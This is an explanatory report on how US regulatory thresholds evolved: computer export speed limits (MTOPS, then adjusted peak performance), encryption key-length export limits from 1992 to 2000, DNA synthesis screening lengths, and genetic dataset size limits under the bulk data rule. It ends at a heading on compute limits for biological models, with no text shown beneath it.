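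By 2002, computers at or below the 190,000 limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs, as GAO calculated from the department's data. Another country could not necessarily have done 98% of the same work with the computers alone, but the limit now restricted only the fastest machines. Defense officials told GAO that the limit was based on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military applications.

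GAO objected that the agencies had not analysed how the increases would affect American security, though it did not show that any of them had harmed it. It had some evidence that this analysis mattered. A 2001 report from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers examine gaps in their programme. The President's report of December 2001 discussed countries without the skill to use fast computers, but not how useful such computers would be to China or Russia.

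### Clusters of ordinary machines

The parts for a cluster were freely available even where an equivalent single machine was restricted. In early 2000 exporters could ship processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence, and the operating software for a cluster was on the internet.

A Commerce advisory committee reported in May 1999 that builders had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS by clustering readily available components. That was ten times the civilian limit for tier 3 at the time. It was still two and a half times the August 2000 limit, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The President's reports that year named clustering as one reason computing power was spreading but did not mention the 70,000 figure. An analysis from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory,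 warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

The MTOPS rating was also a poor measure of clusters. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and left out the links between processors, which often determine whether a cluster is useful. Experts who met in December 1997 found that even for ordinary commercial systems, actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen. Raising the limit would not have corrected these flaws. Commerce's advisers examined three replacements for MTOPS, but each still measured individual machines, so none solved the problem of clusters.

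How much a cluster could do was in dispute. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. Operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between the processors, disks and archive, and without a manufacturer's software they had to do much of this by hand.

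In 2002, the State Department defended the 190,000 limit, arguing that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. The Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster does not match a stand-alone fast computer. GAO agreed with Defense and complained that the higher limit would let countries import machines they had struggled to build. In 2000, however, GAO had called the whole control system ineffective because of clusters.

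These positions are easier to reconcile if the type of work matters, since code-breaking splits well across a network and explosion simulations do not. A limit on single machines could therefore still slow some military work without affecting the rest. The 190,000 limit was nearly three times the speed of the fastest cluster that Commerce's advisers had reported in 1999. Clusters had no doubt become faster since then, but the President's report included no figure showing that they had reached the new limit.

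### Adjusted peak performance

The agencies finally reviewed the measure itself in 2004, and in December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed on a replacement called *adjusted peak performance* (APP). It took effect in the United States in April 2006 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of additions and multiplications it can perform per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. This gives a rate R. The exporter then weights each rate and adds up the results:

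APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A *vector processor* has instructions that apply one calculation to a whole row of numbers at once, which suits large scientific simulations. The result is in *weighted teraflops* (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second. At the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT, a machine with ordinary processors needed a licence above 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector machine needed one above about 0.83 trillion.

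The weights correct for the difference between theoretical and useful speed. Officials compared both kinds of machine on a standard test and a range of applications, and vector machines did far better for the same peak speed. BIS described the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation. Under MTOPS, a rack of cheap chips could have the same rating as a specially built vector computer that was much more useful to a weapons laboratory.

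APP also counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which removes the credit for multimedia instructions. Other proposals since 1999 ranged from counting processors to measuring memory speed and the connections between processors. BIS rejected them because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. The most informative measures were thus also the hardest for exporters to calculate and officials to check.

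The formula mostly leaves out clusters. An exporter adds up only processors that share memory or work together through specially designed hardware, not those connected by a local network. BIS acknowledged that Chinese clusters of ordinary machines were already on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers, and set the limit with them in mind. The control now focused on machines that a buyer could not easily assemble.

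Converting the old limits showed how differently the two measures rank computers. For several lesser limits in the regulations, officials found a chip whose MTOPS rating matched the old limit and calculated its rating under the new formula. A limit of 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT, while a limit of 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT.

The same review found thresholds that nobody had updated. One provision exempted licences for computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a notice to Congress, but the relevant controls had started at 2,000 MTOPS since 1998, so the exemption no longer applied to any computer. A separate anti-terrorism control began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 chip, and BIS converted it to 0.00001 WT. By 2006 that limit covered practically every computer on sale. This was close to the original purpose for sales to embargoed countries, so the falling price of computing did this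 rule little harm.

### What 0.75 WT left under control

Every computer rated at 190,000 MTOPS or less also fell below 0.75 WT, and so did some faster ones. BIS expected licence applications for fast computers to drop by about 90%, which meant six fewer applications over the next six months. There had been hundreds of applications in fiscal year 1995.

Commerce had licensed 29 fast computers for export to countries of concern since the 2002 increase, all with extensive conditions. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), all but one would no longer need a licence or conditions. GAO could not work out how officials chose the 0.75 threshold over the other values they considered. It also questioned their reliance on the Top500, a list whose entries come from the machines' owners and makers. Commerce answered that every entrant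 must submit test results and accept random verification, and that Defense had compared the list with its own tests.

The Defense Department now argued that it was impractical to fully assess the military uses because there were too many and they changed too quickly. It also said that a fast computer lasts only three to six years, so many of the exported ones were already becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a machine too old for the American government could still be useful to another country. That seems right for a country starting from a lower level, but it applies equally to every limit since 1996, so it does not help to choose between them.

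### From 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops

The limit continued to rise under the new formula, usually after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to an increase. They agreed on one in December 2009, and the President reported it to Congress on 7 February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out another in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), nine months after the members had agreed on it. The members agreed on a further increase in December 2021. BIS published it in February 2023 in its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), and the new computer entry took effect that March. This raised the limit from 29 to 70 WT, according to the law firm BakerHostetler's summary, *US Department of Commerce Updates the Commerce Control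 List*, and 70 WT still seems to be the limit.

The limit rose from 0.75 WT in April 2006 to 70 WT in March 2023, a factor of about 93. It doubled every 31 months on average, half the pace of 1996 to 2002. A 15-month delay between agreeing on a new limit and applying it is therefore less damaging than it would have been in 2000, when the ratings of ordinary chips could double in well under a year.

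The limit now covers only a narrow class of machines. A computer with non-vector processors must perform more than 233 trillion 64-bit operations per second to exceed 70 WT. When BIS set the 2006 limit, it gave the example of a dual-core Itanium chip, rated at 0.0384 WT, that it expected by the end of 2007. A machine with 20 of those chips would have exceeded the limit then, but it would take more than 1,800 to exceed today's. The 2006 formula also gives a rating of zero to any processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers, however fast it is with shorter ones. AI chips often do most of their work on shorter numbers, and BIS controls them under separate entries that use a different speed measure, total processing performance. BIS revised those entries in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

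## Key-length limits on exported encryption, 1992–2000

While officials kept raising the speed limit on exported computers, the United States also limited the strength of exported encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right *key*, a secret string of ones and zeros, can read it. American companies could freely sell encryption software abroad only if it used short keys. The government restricted long keys because its intelligence agencies could not read messages that foreigners protected with them.

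Before 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, blocked nearly all encryption exports under old regulations that defined cryptography as a weapon. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the agency compromised after a congressman introduced a bill to lift the restrictions on all commercially available encryption programs. In July 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association agreed that companies could export mass-market programs that used one of two approved ciphers, RC2 and RC4. The NSA limited keys to 40 bits, as Simson Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption*. The government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key, was not approved for mass-market exports. Industry representatives could ask the NSA for looser limits twice a year.

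### One bit every 18 months

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one by one, and on average finds the right one after 2^(n−1) tries. That is about 550 billion tries for a 40-bit key and about 36 quadrillion for a 56-bit key, which is 2^16, or 65,536, times as many.

A key search splits perfectly among machines. Twice as many machines finish in half the time, so the cost of each key stays the same. If c is the price of one try today, and that price halves every 18 months, the average cost of finding an n-bit key in t years is:

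c × 2^(n − 1 − t/1.5)

The cost of finding a key by brute force halves every 18 months, as if the key had lost one bit. A 56-bit DES key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so the cost of finding it takes 16 × 1.5 = 24 years to fall to what a 40-bit key cost to find at the start.

The formula assumes that attackers keep using the same kind of hardware, but they didn't. In 1992 Garfinkel wrote that breaking a 40-bit key would take a year on a computer that ran 100 million instructions per second. By late 1995 a $400 card could do it in five hours on average, about 1,750 times as fast. The 18-month rule predicts a factor of less than five over that period.

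Most of the difference came from specialised chips. A $200 chip that its owner could reprogram for a single task tested 30 million DES keys a second, about 1,000 times as many as a PC, at a tenth of the price. An attacker who switched to it could test 10,000 times as many keys for the same money, a gain of 13 bits of key length that would otherwise have taken 20 years of falling prices. A chip designed only for key searches tested about 130 times as many keys again for the same money, which added another seven bits.

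### What attackers could afford in 1995

These hardware figures come from *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), a study by seven cryptographers and computer scientists. They estimated how quickly attackers with different budgets could find a key, and how long a key had to be to stop them.

| Attacker | Budget | Tool | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
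|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | Tiny | Idle computers | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Casual hacker | $400 | Reprogrammable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | Reprogrammable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
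| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

The exportable 40-bit key was too short to stop even the weakest attacker. Two French students had already found one in a few days, at no cost to themselves, using idle computers at their school. With its price spread over three years of constant use, a reprogrammable chip could recover 40-bit keys for about eight cents each and 56-bit keys for about $5,000 each. Custom chips cut the cost of recovering a 56-bit key to $38.

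Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection in 1995, and at least 90 bits for new systems, whose data might have to stay secret for 20 years. Under the 18-month rule, a key loses just over 13 bits of strength in 20 years, which they rounded up to 14. By the same calculation, the 56-bit DES key was about as strong when the government proposed the standard in 1975 as a 70-bit key was in 1995. The recommended lengths are minimums because Blaze and colleagues assumed that attackers would have no faster method than trying every key.

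The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, paid for the one-day meeting behind the study, and IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) says the group hired the researchers. Software companies had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and the estimate for custom chips was tested in practice in 1998.

### The case for a limit and the case against it

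In 1996, President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list but kept export controls on it. He argued that encryption used abroad could harm national security and foreign policy, and that international criminals could use it to threaten Americans.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, examined this case in detail in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Thirteen of its 16 members had clearance to see the classified evidence. The committee concluded that export controls had been reasonably effective at containing American encryption hardware. Software was harder to contain because it crosses borders easily. The committee expected encryption to spread in the long run whatever the government did, but thought that some controls would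 "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust.

It also found that the limit was hurting the people it was meant to protect. American companies had to exchange sensitive information with foreign partners whose encryption was weaker, so an eavesdropper could attack the foreign end. Many software makers preferred to sell one version worldwide, so they weakened their domestic products too, though no law required this. If foreign customers turned to foreign suppliers for stronger encryption, American companies would lose sales and the government would know less about the products in use.

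An outdated computer limit had mainly burdened sellers, because a computer below the limit still did its job however cheap faster ones became. A 40-bit encryption product, however, gave its buyer less protection every year, and a later change in the rules could not protect messages that someone had already recorded. According to Blaze and colleagues, encrypting data with a 128-bit key usually took little more computing than with a 40-bit key. Buyers therefore had no economic reason to accept a short key, and foreign programmers faced no cost barrier to offering a long one.

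The committee recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export and adjusting the limit "upward periodically" after that. It judged that 56 bits met most commercial needs, whereas Blaze and colleagues considered them inadequate against any well-funded attacker. The committee also reasoned that foreign customers would probably accept DES, and that intelligence agencies would be better off facing DES than stronger encryption from a foreign supplier.

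That strategy needs a key long enough to satisfy buyers but short enough for the NSA to break, and the estimates in the table suggest that this range was narrow. Stopping a company with $10 million took 70 bits, and stopping an agency with $300 million took 75. Each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key, so a budget 30 times as large covers only about five more bits. Both ends of the range rise by one bit every 18 months, so any fixed length stays inside it for seven and a half years at most. In 1995, neither 40 nor 56 bits was in the range.

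In January 1996, IBM agreed to give the American government 24 bits of each 64-bit key in the export version of Lotus Notes, as IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) reported. The government then had to find only the remaining 40 bits, while any other eavesdropper had to find all 64, which took about 17 million times as much work. Ray Ozzie, the product's developer, called the deal "short-term" and did not think it was the right long-term solution.

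### Fifty-six bits in exchange for key recovery

The government wanted encryption products to support *key recovery*, which let officials with legal authority obtain the readable text without the user's cooperation, typically because an approved agent held a copy of the key. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) let companies export 56-bit products without this feature until the end of 1998 if they committed to making or marketing products that had it. Companies had to report progress every six months to keep the permission. The government was offering the higher limit as a reward for this commitment, not simply because it had concluded that 56-bit encryption was now harmless.

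Mass-market software with 40-bit keys needed only a one-time review, which took seven working days. A company asked the Commerce Department for a sample text and a key, encrypted the text with its product and sent back the result, so officials could check that the product used an approved cipher. The rule also prohibited products that ran both approved ciphers over the same data or let users change the key length. Encrypting data more than once can make it much harder to break, so buyers could otherwise have combined the permitted ciphers to get around the export limit, as computer buyers did by clustering permitted machines.

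Foreign availability had dominated the argument over computers, but it did not count for encryption. The President had determined that exports could cause harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He added that the facts about foreign products could not be disclosed to the public or a court without exposing classified information. A year later, Trusted Information Systems, a security company, counted 281 foreign products that contained DES, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. 56-bit encryption was therefore clearly on sale outside American control, though the count does not show how good those products were or how well they sold. American software also still had other features that foreign customers wanted.

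### The 1998 key-search machine

American officials had maintained that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. To disprove this, EFF built a machine that connected an ordinary PC to a large array of custom chips. It took less than a year to build and cost under $250,000. On 15 July 1998 the machine found a 56-bit key in a public contest after searching for 56 hours at more than 88 billion keys a second. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet. Whitfield Diffie, who co-wrote the 1996 study, pointed out that nobody could hide such a huge collaboration, so it was no threat to real secrets, but a single machine in a private room was.

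The 56-hour search was somewhat lucky, because the machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. At that speed, an average search would take 4.7 days, nearly 40 times the three hours that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for $300,000 worth of custom chips. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, most of EFF's money went on one-time research and design, which probably explains part of the gap because it left less for chips. A second machine would have been much cheaper. Their estimate was too optimistic for a first attempt, but the official claim was much further off. At the same speed, a search for a 40-bit key would take about six seconds on average.

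EFF published the complete design as a printed book. It kept the book off the internet because the export rules covered encryption source code in electronic form but not on paper.

### To 64 bits and then to any length

Two months after the contest, the administration announced that it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. The rule appeared in the Federal Register (1998) on 31 December, more than five months after EFF had publicly broken a 56-bit key. It let companies export most 56-bit products, after a technical review, to all but seven countries. Makers of approved 40-bit mass-market software could upgrade it to 56 bits without a new review.

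In 1998, export rules stopped limiting key length for some customers. In September, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed keys of any length for banks in specified countries. The December rule did the same for insurers, online merchants and most health organisations in listed countries, and for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies almost everywhere. Officials had also come to consider the buyer when controlling computer exports.

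A 1999 U.S. Senate bill would have lifted export limits on all products with keys of up to 64 bits, and on products with longer keys when foreign products of the same strength were generally available. The key-length limit would have risen automatically as stronger foreign products became generally available. The administration opposed the encryption bills in that Congress, but in September 1999 it announced a broader relaxation of its own.

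The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect that January, let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review. Companies could also export widely available retail products to governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence, and the embargo on seven countries remained. Mass-market products of up to 64 bits faced the fewest restrictions, following an agreement among the Wassenaar members. Industry seemed satisfied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, but privacy groups still worried about government surveillance.

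Falling computing costs cannot explain the size of these increases. Seven and a half years passed between the 1992 agreement and the 2000 rule. With costs halving every 18 months, a limit five bits longer, or 45 bits, would have kept the NSA's cost of breaking a permitted key about the same, assuming the agency had specialised hardware from the start. The 64-bit limit made breaking a key more than 500,000 times as expensive, and most customers could now buy products with no key-length limit. Indexing the limit to the price of computing would have preserved the government's access but left buyers with keys that a hobbyist could break.

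The 64-bit line itself lasted only until June 2002, when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended mass-market treatment to products with longer keys.

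## Limits on DNA orders, genetic data and biological models, 2010–2026

The American limits on exported computers and encryption rose as computing became cheaper, but the length at which a DNA order calls for a security check has fallen, from 200 letters in the federal guidance of 2010 to 50 in the federal policy of November 2026. Officials wanted suppliers to check more short pieces of DNA because these had become more useful. Governments have also set two newer kinds of biological threshold. One is based on the number of people in a genetic dataset, and falling costs have affected it much less. The other was a limit on training compute for biological AI models, which at least one model had passed before the limit existed.

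### Screening DNA by length

A laboratory can order a piece of DNA by sending the sequence to a supplier as a text file, and the supplier posts back the molecule. The text uses four letters, one for each type of *nucleotide*, the chemical unit of DNA. In double-stranded DNA the nucleotides come in pairs, so biologists measure its length in base pairs. To *screen* an order, the supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

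Suppliers began screening DNA orders on their own. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the company Blue Heron tested screening software after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook produced live poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order 78 of the smallpox genome's about 185,000 base pairs, delivered to a house in London. Suppliers reportedly did not screen pieces shorter than 100 base pairs at the time because of the risk of false alarms, and most of them sold short pieces, not whole genes.

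In 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without authorisation, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law used a limit based on similarity, defining the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence. That definition arguably covers vaccinia, the harmless relative that doctors use as the smallpox vaccine, so in 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law.

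The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the first federal guidance on screening DNA orders. It released a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, in 2009 and the final version in October 2010. The final version recommended that suppliers compare each 200-base-pair stretch of an order with known sequences, but following it was voluntary. According to Epstein and colleagues, the officials who planned the guidance preferred it to legislation partly because guidance is easier to update as the science changes. HHS kept the 200-base-pair length unchanged for 13 years.

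A short stretch of DNA is harder to judge than a long one because more organisms tend to have it, which makes a match weaker evidence of danger. A harmless bacterium may share many stretches letter for letter with a dangerous relative because both inherited them from a common ancestor. Unrelated sequences of even 50 letters almost never match by chance, since there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of that length.

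### Why the limit fell to 50

Suppliers charged several dollars per base pair of DNA in the early 2000s, and by the late 2010s the cheapest charged less than ten cents. Lower prices let more people order DNA of any length. The useful length limit for screening fell because biologists also got better at joining short pieces into long ones, so buyers no longer needed to order a long piece to get one. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that new assembly techniques have made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own. They want suppliers to screen "ever shorter" pieces.

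Export officials had faced a similar problem when buyers linked permitted computers into clusters. The comparison is imperfect because DNA fragments, unlike a computer cluster, are not ready to use. Epstein and colleagues note that some biosecurity specialists regard ordering short DNA as only the first step in a complicated process, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen.

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) lowered the recommended minimum length for screening to 50 nucleotides, gave suppliers time to adapt, and extended screening to RNA and single-stranded DNA. In April 2024, the White House science office issued a framework under which recipients of federal life-science grants would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that met its requirements, according to ASPR's official page, *2024 OSTP Framework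 for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From 13 October 2026, exactly three years after HHS published its guidance, the minimum length would drop to 50 nucleotides. Suppliers would then also have to look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a listed organism, and consider whether several short sequences could form a longer dangerous one.

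Cutting the screening length from 200 nucleotides to 50 adds little computing for a long order. Under the first stage, suppliers screened each 200-nucleotide window of a sequence, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. An order of 1,000 nucleotides has 801 such windows and 951 windows of 50 nucleotides, only 19% more. The expense comes from screening short orders that suppliers could previously ignore and from having people review false alarms.

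Suppose a supplier charges P per nucleotide for an order of N nucleotides. The automatic check costs s per order, a fraction f of orders raise an alarm, and a person's review of one alarm costs h. Screening then takes up this share of the order's price:

(s + f × h) / (P × N)

To take invented numbers, if P is 10 cents, f is 1%, h is $50 and s is zero, screening costs an average of 50 cents per order. That is 2.5% of a $20 order for 200 nucleotides, but 10% of a $5 order for 50. If the price of DNA halves, the share for the short order doubles to 20%. If better software then cuts false alarms to one order in a thousand, that share falls to 2%.

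Cheaper synthesis makes a lower limit more necessary but also harder to pay for. By 2009, according to Epstein and colleagues, the price per nucleotide was falling so far that suppliers had little margin left for human review. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human reviewers with an automatic check against a fixed list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the plan within months after criticism.

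Better software can reduce the cost of screening DNA orders, and some of it is now free. *Closing the implementation gap*, a paper on screening in Europe, describes the open-source tools that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science gives to suppliers. Free tools matter most to small companies that could not develop their own, but they don't remove the whole cost. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a DNA supplier, writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a sale. A competitor that doesn't screen may get the order instead.

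Screening software also needs updates. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening programs could miss some protein sequences that AI had redesigned, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The tests were done only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies distributed fixes before the paper appeared. A shorter length limit would not have solved this problem, because the missed sequences were too different from those in the databases.

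### What is in force in December 2026

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office missed the deadline. Suppliers had a published date for the framework's second stage, the 50-nucleotide limit, but little certainty about whether it still applied. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October 2026 that the change was due in 11 days and that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

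On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, the White House replaced the framework with a national policy, NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

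The government is phasing in these duties over 340 days, so the policy takes full effect in October 2027. As of December 2026, the 50-nucleotide limit is settled federal policy, but most suppliers have not yet had to prove that they apply it.

| Date | Document | Length | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | HHS guidance | 200 base pairs | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | HHS guidance | 50 nucleotides, after a transition | Voluntary |
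| April 2024 | White House framework | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | Condition of federal funding; replaced in November 2026 |
| October 2024 | UK guidance | 50 nucleotides | Voluntary |
| November 2026 | NSTM-6 | 50 nucleotides | Condition of federal funding; full force in October 2027 |

NSTM-6 has stronger penalties than the framework had. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, or suppliers that sell only to them, so lowering its length threshold does not affect them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded organizations make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. An estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens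 has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays in Chinese related objections that several biologists raised in comments to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but argued that a determined buyer could still get around a 50-nucleotide limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory, but not the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do its part in time.

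For new benchtop machines, the policy moves the check from the supplier to the device, which must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised. A laboratory that makes its own DNA places no order, which matters for the future of the length limit. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. They also accept that synthesis screening in general could become less reliable than they had hoped, in which case they would spend their money on other work.

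Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to the rest of the market. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would review the rules every two years, while NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years. Both intervals are much shorter than the 13 years the 2010 limit lasted.

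Support for a general requirement is unusually broad. Major American suppliers have endorsed one, as have the researchers, security experts and former White House officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in June. The industry's reason, according to Gammack, is that careful companies lose business to careless ones under voluntary rules. Mehta and Hopkins argue for legislation in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), but they also warn that large suppliers may gain from rules that small ones struggle to afford.

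Mehta and Hopkins also survey other countries. Britain's October 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect it to be adopted until 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers follow an industry standard. American buyers account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to follow American rules to sell to them, so Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could affect about half of the world's orders.

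### Counting people in a genetic dataset

Governments worry about genetic data because a genome identifies its owner for life and reveals things about relatives. The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts transfers of such data to China, Russia and four other countries, and to companies and people with close ties to them. The rule sets lower thresholds for data the department considers more sensitive. Genomic data counts as "bulk" once it covers more than 100 Americans. The threshold is 1,000 for other "omic" data, such as measurements of a person's proteins or RNA, 10,000 for health or financial records, and 100,000 for ordinary identifiers such as names linked to device numbers.

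China also bases its threshold on the number of people. Under rules that took effect in July 2023, an organisation needs a security review before it gives foreigners the genome or exome sequences of more than 500 people, if the transfer could affect public health or national security. (An exome is the part of a genome that codes for proteins.) Reviewers can also examine data from important family lines or particular regions, regardless of the number of people. Data from a few dozen members of a family with a rare inherited disease may be more useful to a researcher than data from thousands of unrelated people.

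Neither count depends on the cost of collecting the data, which has changed enormously. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked this cost since 2001. Its figures cover production, including labour, chemicals and machines, but leave out most of the later analysis.

| Date | One genome | 100 genomes | 500 genomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | $9.5 billion | $47.6 billion |
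| October 2010 | $29,000 | $2.9 million | $14.5 million |
| May 2022, the institute's latest figure | $525 | $52,500 | $262,500 |
| Prices that machine makers have advertised since 2022 | $80–200 | $8,000–20,000 | $40,000–100,000 |

The advertised prices cover mainly chemicals, so they are not fully comparable with the rows above. By the institute's figures, the cost fell by a factor of about 180,000 in just under 21 years, halving every 14 months on average. It halved roughly every nine months until 2010 and every two years after that.

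In 2001 the American limit would have covered nobody, because no organisation had sequenced 100 people. In 2010 it would have covered a few large projects, such as the 1000 Genomes Project, whose first results, published that October, included low-accuracy whole genomes of 179 people. Today a hospital department can afford to sequence 100 genomes, and a company selling ancestry tests can have data on millions of customers. The Justice Department's definition also includes partial sequences and genetic test results, so passing the limit can cost less than sequencing 100 full genomes.

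If the department had set its threshold at $2.9 million, the cost of sequencing 100 genomes in October 2010, the rule would have exempted the data of about 5,500 people by May 2022, because the same sum then bought that many genomes. A threshold of 100 people avoids this problem, though it now also covers many small and ordinary holders.

The rule also covers fewer harmless cases because it applies to transfers, not possession. A hospital with 10,000 genomes has no duty under the rule until it gives access to someone who is in a listed country or has close ties to one. The rule also exempts some federally funded research and many clinical trials. The department adds up everything the same recipient has obtained over the preceding 12 months, so splitting a dataset into smaller deliveries does not restart the count. As with computers in the 1990s, the restrictions depend heavily on who the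 recipient is, which is harder to establish than a quantity.

Companies and researchers can still object that a threshold of 100 genomes is too low. That many would be of almost no use to a foreign government trying to get ahead in medicine with American data, because researchers need many thousands to find the small effects that most genes have on common diseases. A threshold meant to prevent that harm would be far higher. The limit of 100 is easier to defend as protection against tracking or blackmailing individuals. One genome may be enough for that, so 100 looks like a compromise that spares the smallest studies.

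The number of records in a dataset also does not fully determine how much harm each record can do. In 2018 the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and his colleagues studied a consumer genetic database of 1.28 million people and found that about 60% of searches for an American of European descent would turn up a third cousin or closer relative, often close enough to help identify the person. A dataset stripped of names therefore becomes easier to link to real people as other databases grow. The Justice Department avoided part of this problem by counting anonymised and encrypted data the same way as data with names attached.

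A bill introduced in September 2026 would instead select systems by the type of data they hold. It would make the US cybersecurity agency responsible for protecting "genetic data systems", according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. That criterion suits the agency's duty to give advice and training, but a ban on transfers needs a sharper boundary because a company has to know in advance whether a sale is legal.

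### The 10^23 limit for biological models

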